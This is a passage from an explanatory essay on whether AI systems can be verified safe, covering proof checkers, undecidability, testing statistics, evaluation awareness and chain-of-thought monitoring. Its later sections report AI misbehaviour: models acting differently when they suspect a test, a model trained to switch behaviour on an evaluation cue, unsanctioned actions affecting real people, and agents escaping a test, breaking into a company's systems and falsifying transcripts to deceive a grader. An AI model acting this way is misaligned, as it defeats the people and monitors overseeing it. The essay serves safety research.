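Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement but would reject any proof of it. A mistake that makes a statement too weak is more dangerous, because Lean will then accept a proof. If the hospital's engineers accidentally state rule R for adults only, they could get a valid proof that does not cover children.

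An expert can spot the mistake in the statement of Fermat's theorem at a glance, but longer statements are harder to check. An AI system recently proved the classification of finite simple groups, a huge theorem about symmetry, and the statement alone depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the hardest definitions. The strongest evidence that the statement is right is that the system proved it, since a garbled version would probably be false.

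Readers might also assume that a proof covers more than it does. Of 290 theorems that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, the code for about 38 did not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI had not claimed that it did.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) raise a related problem in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*. When an AI translates a written proof into Lean, it can change the argument until Lean accepts it, so the written proof may still be wrong. They argue that this mismatch exists in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. However, if the theorem is stated correctly in Lean, the Lean proof establishes it even when the written argument is wrong, and that would be enough for the hospital.

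### When the checker is wrong

The kernel can also have bugs. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known open problem about whole numbers. Lean's kernel accepted it, although the proof was invalid. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the kernel was missing a check, and anyone who knew this could have "proved" any statement. The false proof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independently written checker, through a different bug. Lean's developers fixed the kernel an hour after receiving the bug report.

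The logician Lawrence Paulson wrote in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a false proof that got past a proof assistant's kernel. But when OpenAI helped Lean's developers search for more bugs in the kernel, the independent checker nanoda caught every one they found. A second checker therefore helps, although an attacker can sometimes find flaws in both.

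Breitner's checker, con-leche, comes with a proof, written by Claude under Breitner's supervision, that it accepts only consistent mathematics. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, explains that relying on this proof still means assuming that the official kernel checked it correctly, that a version of set theory is consistent, and that the compiler that translated con-leche has no bug. Breitner therefore used AI to make a second version in another programming language, with its own compiler. As with Wheeler's second compiler, a false proof would now have to get past both versions.

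Anyone who uses a proof checker also relies on the software that displays the result. *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) uses a bug outside the kernel to make Lean show check marks beside a nonsensical proof a few lines long.

These failures are real but rare, and each has made the checkers harder to exploit. Breitner had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked. A Lean proof is about the strongest evidence available for a precise statement about numbers, but such a proof is harder to get for a statement about an AI system.

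### Programs that nobody can predict

In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. This is called the halting problem. Suppose that a program D could always tell. Somebody could then write a program X that takes a program's code and does the following:

1. It asks D whether that program would stop if given its own code as input.
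2. If D answers yes, X runs forever.
3. If D answers no, X stops.

When X is given its own code as input, it runs forever if D answers that it will stop, and it stops if D answers that it will run forever. D is wrong either way, so it cannot exist.

Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends the undecidability of the halting problem to nearly every question about what programs do. If some programs have a certain behaviour and others do not, no program can always tell which have it. This applies to safety because, for any program P, we can write another that runs P in isolation and performs a forbidden act if P stops. The new program is unsafe exactly when P stops, so a perfect safety checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

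Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, works through a concrete example. Goldbach's conjecture states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, as 10 is the sum of 3 and 7. Nobody has proved it, and no counterexample exists below 4 × 10¹⁸. Consider a program that does the following:

1. Start with n = 4.
2. Check whether n is the sum of two primes.
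3. If it is not, perform the forbidden act.
4. Otherwise, add 2 to n and go back to step 2.

Anyone can read and understand this program, which is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true. Pérez-Acle ran it for up to a million steps, and it did nothing forbidden. A similar program, based on the false claim that every square is below one million, first performed the forbidden act at step 1,001, so it would have passed a test that stopped at step 1,000.

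### Violations are easier to confirm than safety

Pérez-Acle imagines a gatekeeper that reads each program an AI assistant writes and decides whether it may run. The gatekeeper needs a certificate for each decision, meaning finite evidence that a machine can check. If a program performs a forbidden act, the number of steps it takes to do so is a certificate, because anyone can run the program for that many steps and see the act occur. But no system of certificates can cover every safe program without also covering some unsafe ones, because a system that covered only the safe programs, and all of them, would solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

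The table gives Pérez-Acle's results for three kinds of rule.

| Rule | Can evidence confirm every violation? | Can evidence confirm every case of compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Never perform the forbidden act | Yes | No |
| Publish the same report whichever of two secrets the program holds | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |
| Any of these, within T steps | Yes | Yes, but sometimes only by running the program for about T steps |

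The second rule is harder than the first because one copy of the report may stop while the other continues, and an observer cannot tell whether that copy has ended or is just slow. With the third rule, a program that has not answered yet may still do so, and one that has answered a thousand requests may never answer the next.

Many individual programs are easy to prove safe, such as one with no instruction for the forbidden act. But if a gatekeeper's rules never certify an unsafe program, somebody can write a safe program that the rules fail to certify. This program searches for a certificate of its own safety and performs the forbidden act if it finds one. If the rules certified it, it would find the certificate and perform the act, so the rules would have certified an unsafe program. Since they never do that, the search always fails and the program is safe. It only needs to be slightly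 longer than the program that checks the certificates.

### What a time limit changes

Real computers run for a limited time, and a hospital could stop any program after an hour. If every program is stopped after T steps, a gatekeeper can always find out whether one is safe by running it in isolation for T steps. It cannot always find out faster, because a program can run the gatekeeper's check on itself and, if the verdict arrives with enough steps left, make it wrong by doing the opposite.

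Pérez-Acle tested eight gatekeepers against programs written to defeat them, with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. Only the gatekeeper that ran each program for the full time was always right, and all the faster ones were wrong every time.

Programs not designed to cause trouble are much easier to check. Among 2.2 million random programs, only 1.6% were unsafe. An eight-step test missed up to 30.2% of the unsafe ones, depending on program length, but a 128-step test missed none. The programs were tiny, so these figures do not carry over to real software. They suggest, though, that the theorems matter most when a program's author is trying to get past the check, as a model aiming to do something forbidden would be.

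### Do the limits apply to M?

Turing's proof does not apply to M itself, because M has a fixed size and reads a limited amount of text. Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, acknowledges that Rice's theorem does not strictly apply to such models either. The obstacle is the amount of computation required. Even for simple networks, checking whether any input breaks a rule belongs to a class of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly in every case.

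Agarwal argues that no check of a model's alignment (whether it behaves as intended) can have all three of these properties:

- it never passes a misaligned model;
- it never rejects an aligned one;
- it always finishes in a reasonable time.

Agarwal's argument has two parts, and the one about computation is stronger. The other uses a toy model that answers 1 when its input is above some threshold and 0 otherwise. The model counts as aligned if the threshold is at most 0.05. Models with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 give different answers only for inputs between those numbers, so a tester who tries no inputs in that range cannot distinguish them. But someone who has the weights could read the threshold directly. This part therefore shows the limits of testing from the outside rather than of proof.

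Rice's theorem becomes relevant again when a model writes and runs programs, as AI agents do. The hospital might know everything about M's weights and still be unable to predict what a program M writes will do.

### Accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning

Perhaps a very capable AI could judge programs that ordinary checkers cannot. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, prove a limit on this too. They define three properties:

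- A system is accurate if it never makes a false claim, though it may answer "don't know".
- It is trusted by a group of people if they all assume that it is accurate.
- It has human-level reasoning if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

The paper proves that no system can have all three properties. In the simplest version, A is a system that judges whether programs stop, and G is a program that queries A about whether G itself will stop. If A answers yes, G runs forever. Otherwise, G stops. An accurate A cannot answer yes, because that would make its answer false, so G stops. Anyone who trusts A can therefore prove that G stops, but A can never answer yes. Training A to handle G does not help, because the new version of A has its own version of G.

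The result also covers whether a program ever does something harmful, provided that A always gives an answer and does nothing harmful itself.

The proof depends on "trust" in the engineers' sense of an assumption. Someone who doubts that A is accurate cannot conclude that G stops. The human's advantage over A comes from assuming that A is accurate, which the human may never have checked.

The definition of human-level reasoning is also very strict, since one contrived puzzle is enough to disqualify a system that outperforms people at everything else. Panigrahy and Sharan accept that their result concerns the worst case and do not claim that humans reason better in general. In practice, the hospital would lose nothing of value by letting A answer "don't know" about G and refusing to run G.

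### Building a system with its proof

These theorems are all about judging every possible program, but the hospital needs only one good program and can choose one that is easy to check.

Pérez-Acle makes the same point formally. A gatekeeper is useful if it admits every program it must admit and none it must refuse, even if it rejects other safe programs. Linux already works this way with small add-on programs, running those it can prove safe and rejecting the rest.

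The hospital's own safeguard, which blocks doses that are too high, is another example. Let L be the maximum dose and d the dose that M suggests. The safeguard releases d if d ≤ L and releases nothing otherwise. Every dose it releases is therefore at most L, even if M is malicious. This one-line proof assumes that the drug list is right, that the computer runs the safeguard correctly, and that doctors see only the doses it releases.

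Tegmark and Omohundro want to build much more of society's technology this way. In *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023), they propose software that carries a proof that it meets its specification, and hardware that refuses to run anything else. A machine that makes DNA would not operate without a proof of safety, for example. They expect that the most powerful systems in use would generally not be neural networks, whose inner workings look "far too messy" to verify easily. Instead, people would use networks to discover useful methods and then turn these into ordinary code. Producing such code takes four steps:

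1. Discover the method.
2. Write the specification.
3. Write code that meets the specification.
4. Prove that it does.

In 2023, they thought the last two steps were the hard ones and predicted that AI would soon help with them. The Lean results of 2026 support that prediction. But the first step includes extracting the method from the network, and a model that reads medical notes may not have learned anything that can be written as tidy code. They wanted people to keep control of the second step, with help from AI.

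They also argued that even a superintelligent AI cannot prove something false. This is true of mathematics, but the Collatz "disproof" shows that an AI-assisted proof can get a faulty checker to accept a falsehood. An AI powerful enough to need such strict control would also be good at finding flaws in the checker.

### A model of the world

The safeguard's proof is about the number that reaches the doctor, but the hospital cares more about what happens to the patient, which depends on facts about the body.

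Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues set out a way to include such facts in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024). A guaranteed safe system has three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world;
- a safety specification, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which shows that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

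The guarantee can be a proof that the system will never break the specification or an upper limit on the probability that it will.

Suppose that a drug becomes toxic above 20 milligrams per litre of blood. A very simple world model treats the body as a tank of volume V, so a dose d gives a concentration of d/V. If V is at least 30 litres for every patient, a dose of up to 600 milligrams is safe, because

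d/V ≤ 600/30 = 20.

A verifier could prove that the system never releases more than 600 milligrams, and therefore that no patient's concentration exceeds the limit. But for a small patient with a V of 20 litres, the same dose gives 30 milligrams per litre. The calculation is correct, but its assumption about V is false for this patient. The model also ignores any drug left from earlier doses.

Dalrymple and colleagues want the world model to err on the side of caution, for example by allowing for the smallest plausible V. They also suggest using several models at once to reflect uncertainty. But they also require the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification, which is very hard for a model of the human body and much harder for a model of society.

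They argue for trying partly because testing is weak. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. They also compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory has since helped bring the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. But engineers achieved this by combining theory with safety margins, inspections and lessons from collapses, not by proving that bridges cannot fall.

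In 2024, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, where Dalrymple worked, launched Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme to develop this approach.

### Dickson's objections

Andrew Dickson set out the main objections in a 2024 essay, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. Proofs are about symbols, so a proof about the physical world is only as good as the model that connects the two. For the threats that worry people most, such as an engineered virus, nobody has a model that is nearly good enough. Predicting what a DNA sequence will do in a human body would require far more knowledge of biology than anyone has, as well as precise measurements of the body. Dickson also doubts that AI will fill these gaps soon enough to help. Finally, a proof about a physical machine holds only while the machine matches the model, so somebody has to keep checking that it does.

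*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel making an older version of the first objection. He pointed out that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories.

These objections are strong against a promise that an AI system will never harm anyone, but much weaker against narrower promises. Tegmark and Omohundro note that it is quite easy to specify that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials, and proving this requires little or no biology. In April 2026, the messaging service Signal, the Beneficial AI Foundation and Lean's developers announced a project to verify Signal's protocol and code (de Moura (2026), in *Lean*). Success would remove some flaws that a dangerous AI system could exploit, though it would not make any AI system safe.

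Even the proposal for a DNA machine might work in a limited form. The machine could refuse any sequence that closely matches one from a list of known pathogens, and somebody could prove that its software does so. The software would compare letters instead of predicting biological effects, but it would miss a dangerous sequence that doesn't closely match any on the list.

### Where verified systems fail

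Formally verified software can still have bugs. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca et al., 2017) examined three formally verified systems that run across several computers and found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results. None was in the protocols that the proofs covered. Eleven were in the unverified code that connected the verified parts to the operating system and network, three were in the specifications, and two were in the verification tools.

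The proofs had prevented protocol mistakes, which are common in unverified systems. The remaining bugs were in the trusted base. Better tools and more verification can deal with most of these, because developers can specify the connecting code and prove that it meets the specification. But such a proof does not show that the specification is right, because it takes the specification as given.

The hospital would have to settle many details of rule R before anyone could prove anything about it. The maximum could apply to a single dose or to a whole day. It might be lower for patients with kidney disease. If M writes "take two tablets" in a note, the rule has to cover the note as well as the number in the dose field. A model that always suggests a dose of zero would obey R, but patients could die for lack of treatment.

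### Why "does no harm" is hard to write down

The hospital might prefer a broader rule, that M does no harm. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that this would need formal definitions of harm and causation, neither of which is easy to give.

Whether something is harmful depends on what it is compared with. Chemotherapy makes patients feel worse than they did the day before, but it may benefit them greatly compared with no treatment. Nobody observes what would have happened to the same patient without it. Every effective drug also carries some risk, so a rule against any chance of harm would forbid all of them. Whoever writes the rule has to decide how much risk is acceptable and whether a benefit to one patient can outweigh a risk to another.

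Causation is also hard to define. One natural definition is that an act caused a death if the patient would have lived without it. Suppose two doctors, unaware of each other, each give a patient a fatal dose. If either doctor had not acted, the other's dose would still have killed the patient, so by this definition neither doctor caused the death. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed better definitions, but the hospital would have to choose one, and the choice would affect which of M's suggestions count as harmful.

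Harm can also come from doing nothing. Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law of Robotics forbids a robot from letting a person come to harm through inaction. Pérez-Acle compares this to the rule that a program must eventually answer every request. Evidence cannot always show whether a program has followed or broken that rule.

The hospital could instead choose something measurable, such as keeping the drug's concentration below the toxic level in at least 99.999% of patients. An engineer can work with this requirement, but choosing it means deciding to leave out pain, side effects and whether the patient needed the drug.

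### Trusting the people who write the rules

Dalrymple and colleagues think society should ideally decide acceptable levels of risk through collective deliberation. Tegmark and Omohundro also want society to agree on the standards, and compare them to the rules for approving new drugs. Agreement would make the standards more legitimate, but somebody would still have to translate them into formal language. If the result resembled the 5,600 lines of definitions behind the classification of finite simple groups, few voters could tell whether it matched what they had agreed to.

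Proofs that take little effort to produce can help with this. A reader commenting on *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) argues that they make it much easier to revise a specification. The hospital could ask an AI to prove consequences of its draft rule, then check whether they make sense. For example, a proof that the rule permits a dose of zero for every patient would reveal a mistake. The hospital could also publish the rule so that outside pharmacists could report errors.

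Such checks find mistakes that somebody thinks to look for. They cannot prove that the rule matches what people want, because that would require a formal statement of what people want. Somebody would have to write that statement too, and the same doubt would apply to it. An AI could draft the rule, but the hospital would then have to trust the AI, which is what it hoped to avoid.

The people who write the rules are therefore part of the trusted base, however good the proofs are. They can make honest mistakes or have interests of their own. If a drug manufacturer persuades them to make its product the default treatment, M could favour that product for every patient, and a proof that M obeys the rules would still be valid.

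## Can tests of behaviour establish a model's values?

The fourth claim on the hospital's list is that M has the values it appears to have and hides no conflicting aims. Without a formal statement of good values, the hospital cannot prove this, but it can observe how M behaves. It might give M thousands of invented patient records and have pharmacists look for answers that serve someone other than the patient.

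### What a clean record shows

Suppose M gives an unacceptable answer to a share p of records. If the tests are independent, the chance that it passes all n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians often ask which p would produce one only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

For small p, the left side is close to e⁻ᵖⁿ. Since e⁻³ is about 0.05, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate p is about 3/n.

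After 10,000 clean tests, the bound is 0.03%, which still allows 300 failures in a million uses. The hospital would need three million clean tests to lower the bound to one in a million. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but a clean record alone can't show that.

The bound is also an average over all records, but the hospital worries that M favours one manufacturer when a doctor is unlikely to notice. If only 100 of the 10,000 tests involve such a situation, the bound for those situations is 3/100, or 3%.

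This calculation assumes that the pharmacists recognise every failure and that the test cases resemble real use, as if the hospital had drawn them at random from its future records. Engineers who test a bridge make a similar assumption about its loads, but an AI model, unlike a bridge, might detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

### When the test gives itself away

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) illustrates the problem with two simulated agents that have to cross a grid containing lava. Blue guardrails always surround the safe bridge in the tests, but only half the time in use. One agent avoids lava everywhere, while the other avoids it when it sees plenty of guardrails and otherwise takes a risky shortcut. Each agent made 100,000 crossings in each setting.

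| Agent | Failures in tests | Failures in use |
|---|---|---|
| Always avoids lava | 0.009% | 0.024% |
| Takes a shortcut when guardrails are scarce | 0.008% | 48.381% |

Eight failures in 100,000 tests would normally put the upper bound on an agent's failure rate at about 0.014%. The second agent's failure rate in use was more than 3,000 times that bound, because the tests did not resemble actual use.

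An agent can pass the tests and fail without the guardrails even if it is not cunning, because it has learned to rely on them. It is more worrying if a model behaves well because it recognises that it is, or may be, in a test. This recognition is called evaluation awareness.

A model can behave differently in tests only if something tells it which situation it is in. Santos-Grueiro turns this into a limit:

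V ≤ √(2I).

V is the largest difference between how often any behaviour occurs in tests and how often it occurs in use. I is the amount of information, in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits), that the model can get from its surroundings about whether it is being tested or used. If tests and real use are equally common, and the model's best guess is right 60% of the time in either, then I is about 0.02 and V is at most 0.2. A harmful behaviour could therefore be up to 20 percentage points more common in use than in tests.

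More realistic tests shrink that gap, but they must be extremely realistic to rule out rare failures. To reduce the gap to 0.03 percentage points, the model's guesses about whether it is being tested would have to be right no more than 50.015% of the time.

### How often models suspect a test

Recent models very often suspect that they are being tested. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, which includes results from its tests of unreleased models. In 96% of runs of one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

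AISI's researchers had described how they measure such suspicion in an earlier study of four models. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, had each model act as a research assistant in an AI company, with opportunities to sabotage safety research. Another model played the user and invented the results of the assistant's actions. The researchers measured evaluation awareness in three ways:

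- They had a model scan the assistant's answers, and its written reasoning where they had access to it, for any mention of being tested. People then reviewed the passages it flagged.
- They showed the assistant two transcripts, one from a test and one from real work, and asked which was the test.
- They asked the assistant at the end of a session whether the session had been a test.

The scan counts any mention of a possible test, however tentative. When reasoning before answering, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned one in 36.3% of cases and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 did in 17.1%. After doing so, models often carried on with the task and later wrote confidently as if the situation were real. GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but the researchers could not see its reasoning.

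If AISI counted the same way for Mythos 5.2, one passing remark was enough to put a run among the 96%. The figure would then measure how often the model raised the question of whether it was in a test, rather than how often it concluded that it was.

The cause of the suspicion also matters. When Souly and colleagues simulated ordinary coding work, no model picked out the simulation more than 62% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The models did much better on the sabotage scenarios, often because the stakes looked unusually high. Suspicion caused by a clumsy simulation would disappear in real use. But if the task itself looks suspicious, it will look just as suspicious in real use, so the test may still represent how the model would behave there. For example, a record in which no pharmacist will review an order for a very profitable drug would look like a trap even if it were real.

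Anthropic uses a narrower measure of evaluation awareness. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, it uses tools that read a model's internal activity, and a judge then scores each test transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the awareness was connected to a specific choice the model made. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more, up from 32% for the earlier Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic does not say whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

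### What suspicion does to behaviour

A model might suspect a test in every run and still behave exactly as it would in real use. Cheema calls this evaluation invariance, and Anthropic asks for it in Claude's constitution. The 96% figure is therefore no evidence that Mythos 5.2 behaves worse outside tests, but it means the hospital could no longer assume that the model behaves the same in tests and in real use.

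The hospital might redo its calculation using only the runs in which M showed no suspicion. If those were 4% of 10,000 clean tests, the remaining 400 would give a bound of 0.75%. Even that may be too optimistic. *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, a post on LessWrong, reports that Anthropic's Mythos model recognised tests and adjusted its behaviour without leaving any trace in its written reasoning. The 400 runs would also tend to be the blandest ones, which provide the least evidence of how M handles temptation.

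Suspicion can also make behaviour worse. In July 2026, AISI asked Claude Mythos 5, which had access to the real internet, to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were part of the test. But it also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. A mistaken belief about the test therefore cannot fully explain its behaviour.

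The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model thinks it is in a simulation. Good behaviour is harder to interpret when the model suspects it is being tested. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether improved training or awareness of being tested explains the difference, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

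According to Anthropic's account, quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, the outside evaluator Apollo Research declined to draw conclusions from its tests of early versions of Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo found no egregious misalignment, but the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo did not think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

### One behaviour, three agents

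Even if the hospital overcame all this and knew exactly what M would do with every possible record, it could not deduce M's values without further assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. Their paper is about how machines might learn what people want by watching them, but the argument applies to any agent.

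They divide an agent into two parts. A reward function, R, gives a score to each action in each situation, and a planner, p, turns those scores into behaviour. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R). Suppose that M always picks the cheaper of two equally good drugs. Three quite different agents would do the same:

| Agent | Score for the cheaper drug | Score for the dearer drug | How it chooses |
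|---|---|---|---|
| Pursues thrift well | 1 | 0 | Takes the highest score |
| Pursues waste perversely | −1 | 0 | Takes the lowest score |
| Has no goal | 0 | 0 | Follows a fixed rule, whatever the scores |

The perverse agent wants to waste the hospital's money but always chooses wrongly. No test can tell these agents apart, because they give the same answer on every record. The same construction works for any behaviour. More generally, for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function.

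Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out the perverse agent. They measure complexity as the length of the shortest computer program that describes the agent. Turning the thrifty agent into the perverse one takes two minus signs, one for the scores and one for the planner, so the program hardly gets longer. The agent with no goal is about as simple as any explanation can be, since every full explanation has to reproduce the behaviour.

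They argue that a realistic account of a person, with goals, biases and memory lapses, is longer than these odd alternatives. An observer who prefers the shortest explanation could therefore choose a wrong one. This part of the argument is less formal, because the length of a program depends on the programming language, and somebody could design a language that makes any favoured explanation short.

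Observers therefore have to assume something about what an agent values or how rational it is. People constantly make such assumptions and mostly agree on them. If a guest reaches for a glass and knocks it over, nobody concludes that she wanted to spill it. The hospital also knows from M's history that it was trained to do well at tasks, and it is hard to see why such training would produce both an inverted goal and a planner that inverts it back. That is a good reason to dismiss the perverse agent, but it relies on knowledge of M's training as well as its behaviour.

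### Goals that come apart later

Even if the hospital could assume that M pursues its goals perfectly, several goals might fit its behaviour. In 2023, Skalse and colleagues worked out which reward functions cannot be distinguished using different kinds of behavioural evidence. Some of the differences between these functions are harmless. For example, a reward function might add points whenever an agent enters a certain situation and deduct the same number when it leaves. These cancel out, so they do not change which plan is best.

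Other differences matter when circumstances change. Suppose that drug A cures 90% of patients with an infection and drug B cures 60%. One model assigns 1 point to each cure. Another assigns 0.9 points to prescribing A and 0.6 to prescribing B, whatever happens to the patient. Each drug's average score is the same under both models, so both always prescribe A.

Now suppose the infection becomes resistant and A cures only 30%. The model that values cures switches to B, while the other keeps prescribing A. The hospital could not have found this difference from its original records, however many it used.

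Varied tests can help. Armstrong and Mindermann cite earlier work showing that an observer could resolve such ambiguities by watching a perfectly rational agent in every possible environment. The hospital could at least invent records in which a usually effective drug has stopped working. But varying the tests would not expose the perverse agent, because it behaves the same as the thrifty one in every environment.

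Santos-Grueiro combines ambiguous values with evaluation awareness in a theorem that makes three assumptions:

1. The tests cover a finite set of situations.
2. A model's behaviour can depend on signs that it is in a test.
3. Two different sets of values lead to the same behaviour in all of the tests and different behaviour elsewhere.

No result from those tests can therefore show which set of values the model has. The third assumption contains most of the conclusion, so the argument depends mainly on whether such pairs of models exist.

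To show that a model can behave differently when it is being tested, Santos-Grueiro trained a small Llama model to output the label "refuse" when told in its instructions that it was being evaluated, and "comply" when told that it was in real use. It did so every time on questions it had not seen before. A tester who used only the evaluation instructions could not have distinguished it from a model that always refuses.

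The disguise depended on the exact wording of the instructions, though. When the instructions were reworded but kept the same meaning, the model gave a valid label in only 960 of 2,880 cases. All but one of those labels were "refuse", whichever setting the instructions described. Testers who varied their wording would have noticed that something was wrong. The experiment proves that a model can switch its behaviour between tests and use, but a more capable model might do so without relying on an exact phrase.

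### Experiments that nobody could run on people

Unlike psychologists studying people, testers can copy a model, erase its memory of earlier tests, and repeat the same situation thousands of times with one detail changed.

To test for the suspected bias, the hospital could write records in which two equivalent drugs are available and randomly assign the manufacturers' names. It could also vary whether the record mentions that a pharmacist will review the order, giving four versions. If M favours one manufacturer only when nobody is checking, its preference for that name should be stronger in records that don't mention a review. With 10,000 records divided evenly among the four versions, chance would rarely produce an apparent effect of more than 4 percentage points.

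This experiment is much better evidence about the bias than 10,000 answers with no apparent fault, because each answer might look reasonable to a pharmacist. But it can reveal only a bias that somebody has thought to look for, and a capable model might recognise that it is being tested. Souly and colleagues found no sabotage in any of the four models they tested, but they warn that a model might sabotage research only when it is highly confident that nobody will catch it, or when some untested trigger appears.

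One could reply that the hospital needs to know only what M will do, not what it values. It makes no difference to a patient whether M picks a cheaper drug because it values thrift or because it tries to be wasteful and fails. This argument is persuasive for a narrow task, especially if a separate safeguard blocks excessive doses.

The argument is less persuasive when M faces untested situations. The two models that prescribed drug A were equally predictable until resistance appeared, and what each would do next depended on what it valued. People ask about values largely because they want to predict behaviour in new circumstances. A model that carries out tasks across a hospital's computer systems will encounter many more new circumstances than one that only suggests doses.

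### Is there a hidden fact to verify?

Philosophers disagree about what, if anything, a system's values are beyond its behaviour. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), Daniel Dennett observed that people often predict what something will do by attributing beliefs and desires to it. A person playing against a chess computer, for example, assumes that it wants to win and knows the rules, then asks what its best move would be, without working through its circuits. In Dennett's view, if this strategy predicts a system's behaviour reliably and in enough detail, the system has beliefs and desires. He also held that if two interpretations predicted the behaviour equally well, no deeper fact would make one of them correct.

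Realists about intent, such as Jerry Fodor, hold that beliefs and desires are states inside a system that cause its behaviour. If so, two systems could behave alike but have different aims, or none. In 1981, Ned Block imagined a machine that holds intelligent conversations by looking up each reply in an enormous table. Most people feel that it does not think, although its replies are as good as a person's. The agent with no goal in Armstrong and Mindermann's example is a small version of Block's machine.

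Someone using Dennett's strategy starts by assuming that the system is rational, and so would describe M as thrifty and ignore the perverse alternative. Armstrong and Mindermann would point out that observation cannot supply this assumption. Dennett defends the assumption on the grounds that it works, but a realist can accept that and still think the assumption may be false of M.

The disagreement between Dennett and Fodor makes little difference to the hospital's main worry. If M favours one manufacturer only when it thinks nobody is checking, that favouritism is part of its behaviour even if the tests missed it, so both could say that M has a hidden bias.

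Dennett and a realist would disagree about a model that behaved impeccably in every possible situation. Dennett would say that it had no contrary intent. The realist would say that it might, and could add that this matters if the developer later retrains the model, because the same training could have different effects on two models that behave identically but are built differently. Dennett could answer that a retrained model is a new system with new behaviour to interpret. The realist would still want to examine the model's internal workings before the retraining, because realists think those workings contain facts about its aims that no record of its behaviour can settle.

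## Can looking inside a model reveal its intent?

Suppose M recommends one manufacturer's drug to a patient when a rival's would work equally well. M may have chosen it at random, or because no pharmacist would review the order. The recommendation is the same either way, but the computation behind it is different, and the hospital could look for traces of that computation in two places.

Many models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. It is ordinary text, in which M might go through the patient's symptoms, compare drugs and settle on one. If M also writes that nobody will check the order, the hospital has evidence of M's aim that the recommendation alone would not provide.

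The other is the model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing each token. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these numbers represent. If they found a pattern that appears when M takes itself to be unobserved, they could check whether it was active when M chose the drug. They could then test whether the pattern influenced the choice by suppressing it and seeing whether M chose differently. In principle, the same approach could show, before any resistance to drug A appears, whether a model prescribes A because it values cures or because it values prescribing A for its own sake.

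Both kinds of evidence can mislead. Written reasoning is another output that training shapes, and activations come without a dictionary.

### Reading what the model writes

A model does a limited amount of computation for each token, so on a long problem it has to keep intermediate results somewhere, most obviously in the text it writes. This makes it hard to carry out a complicated plan without writing some of it down. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a unique opportunity to catch an intent to misbehave, but warns that some misbehaviour will go unnoticed and that the opportunity may be fragile.

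An incident in July 2026 shows both the promise and the weakness. AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. As Henry (2026) recounts in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, OpenAI reported that its current monitor of written reasoning was not running at the time, but would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. Investigators from two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, later worked from about 1,300 transcripts. But the agents had believed that a grader would read their transcripts and researched how to alter or delete them. METR found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated and could not rule out having missed better ones.

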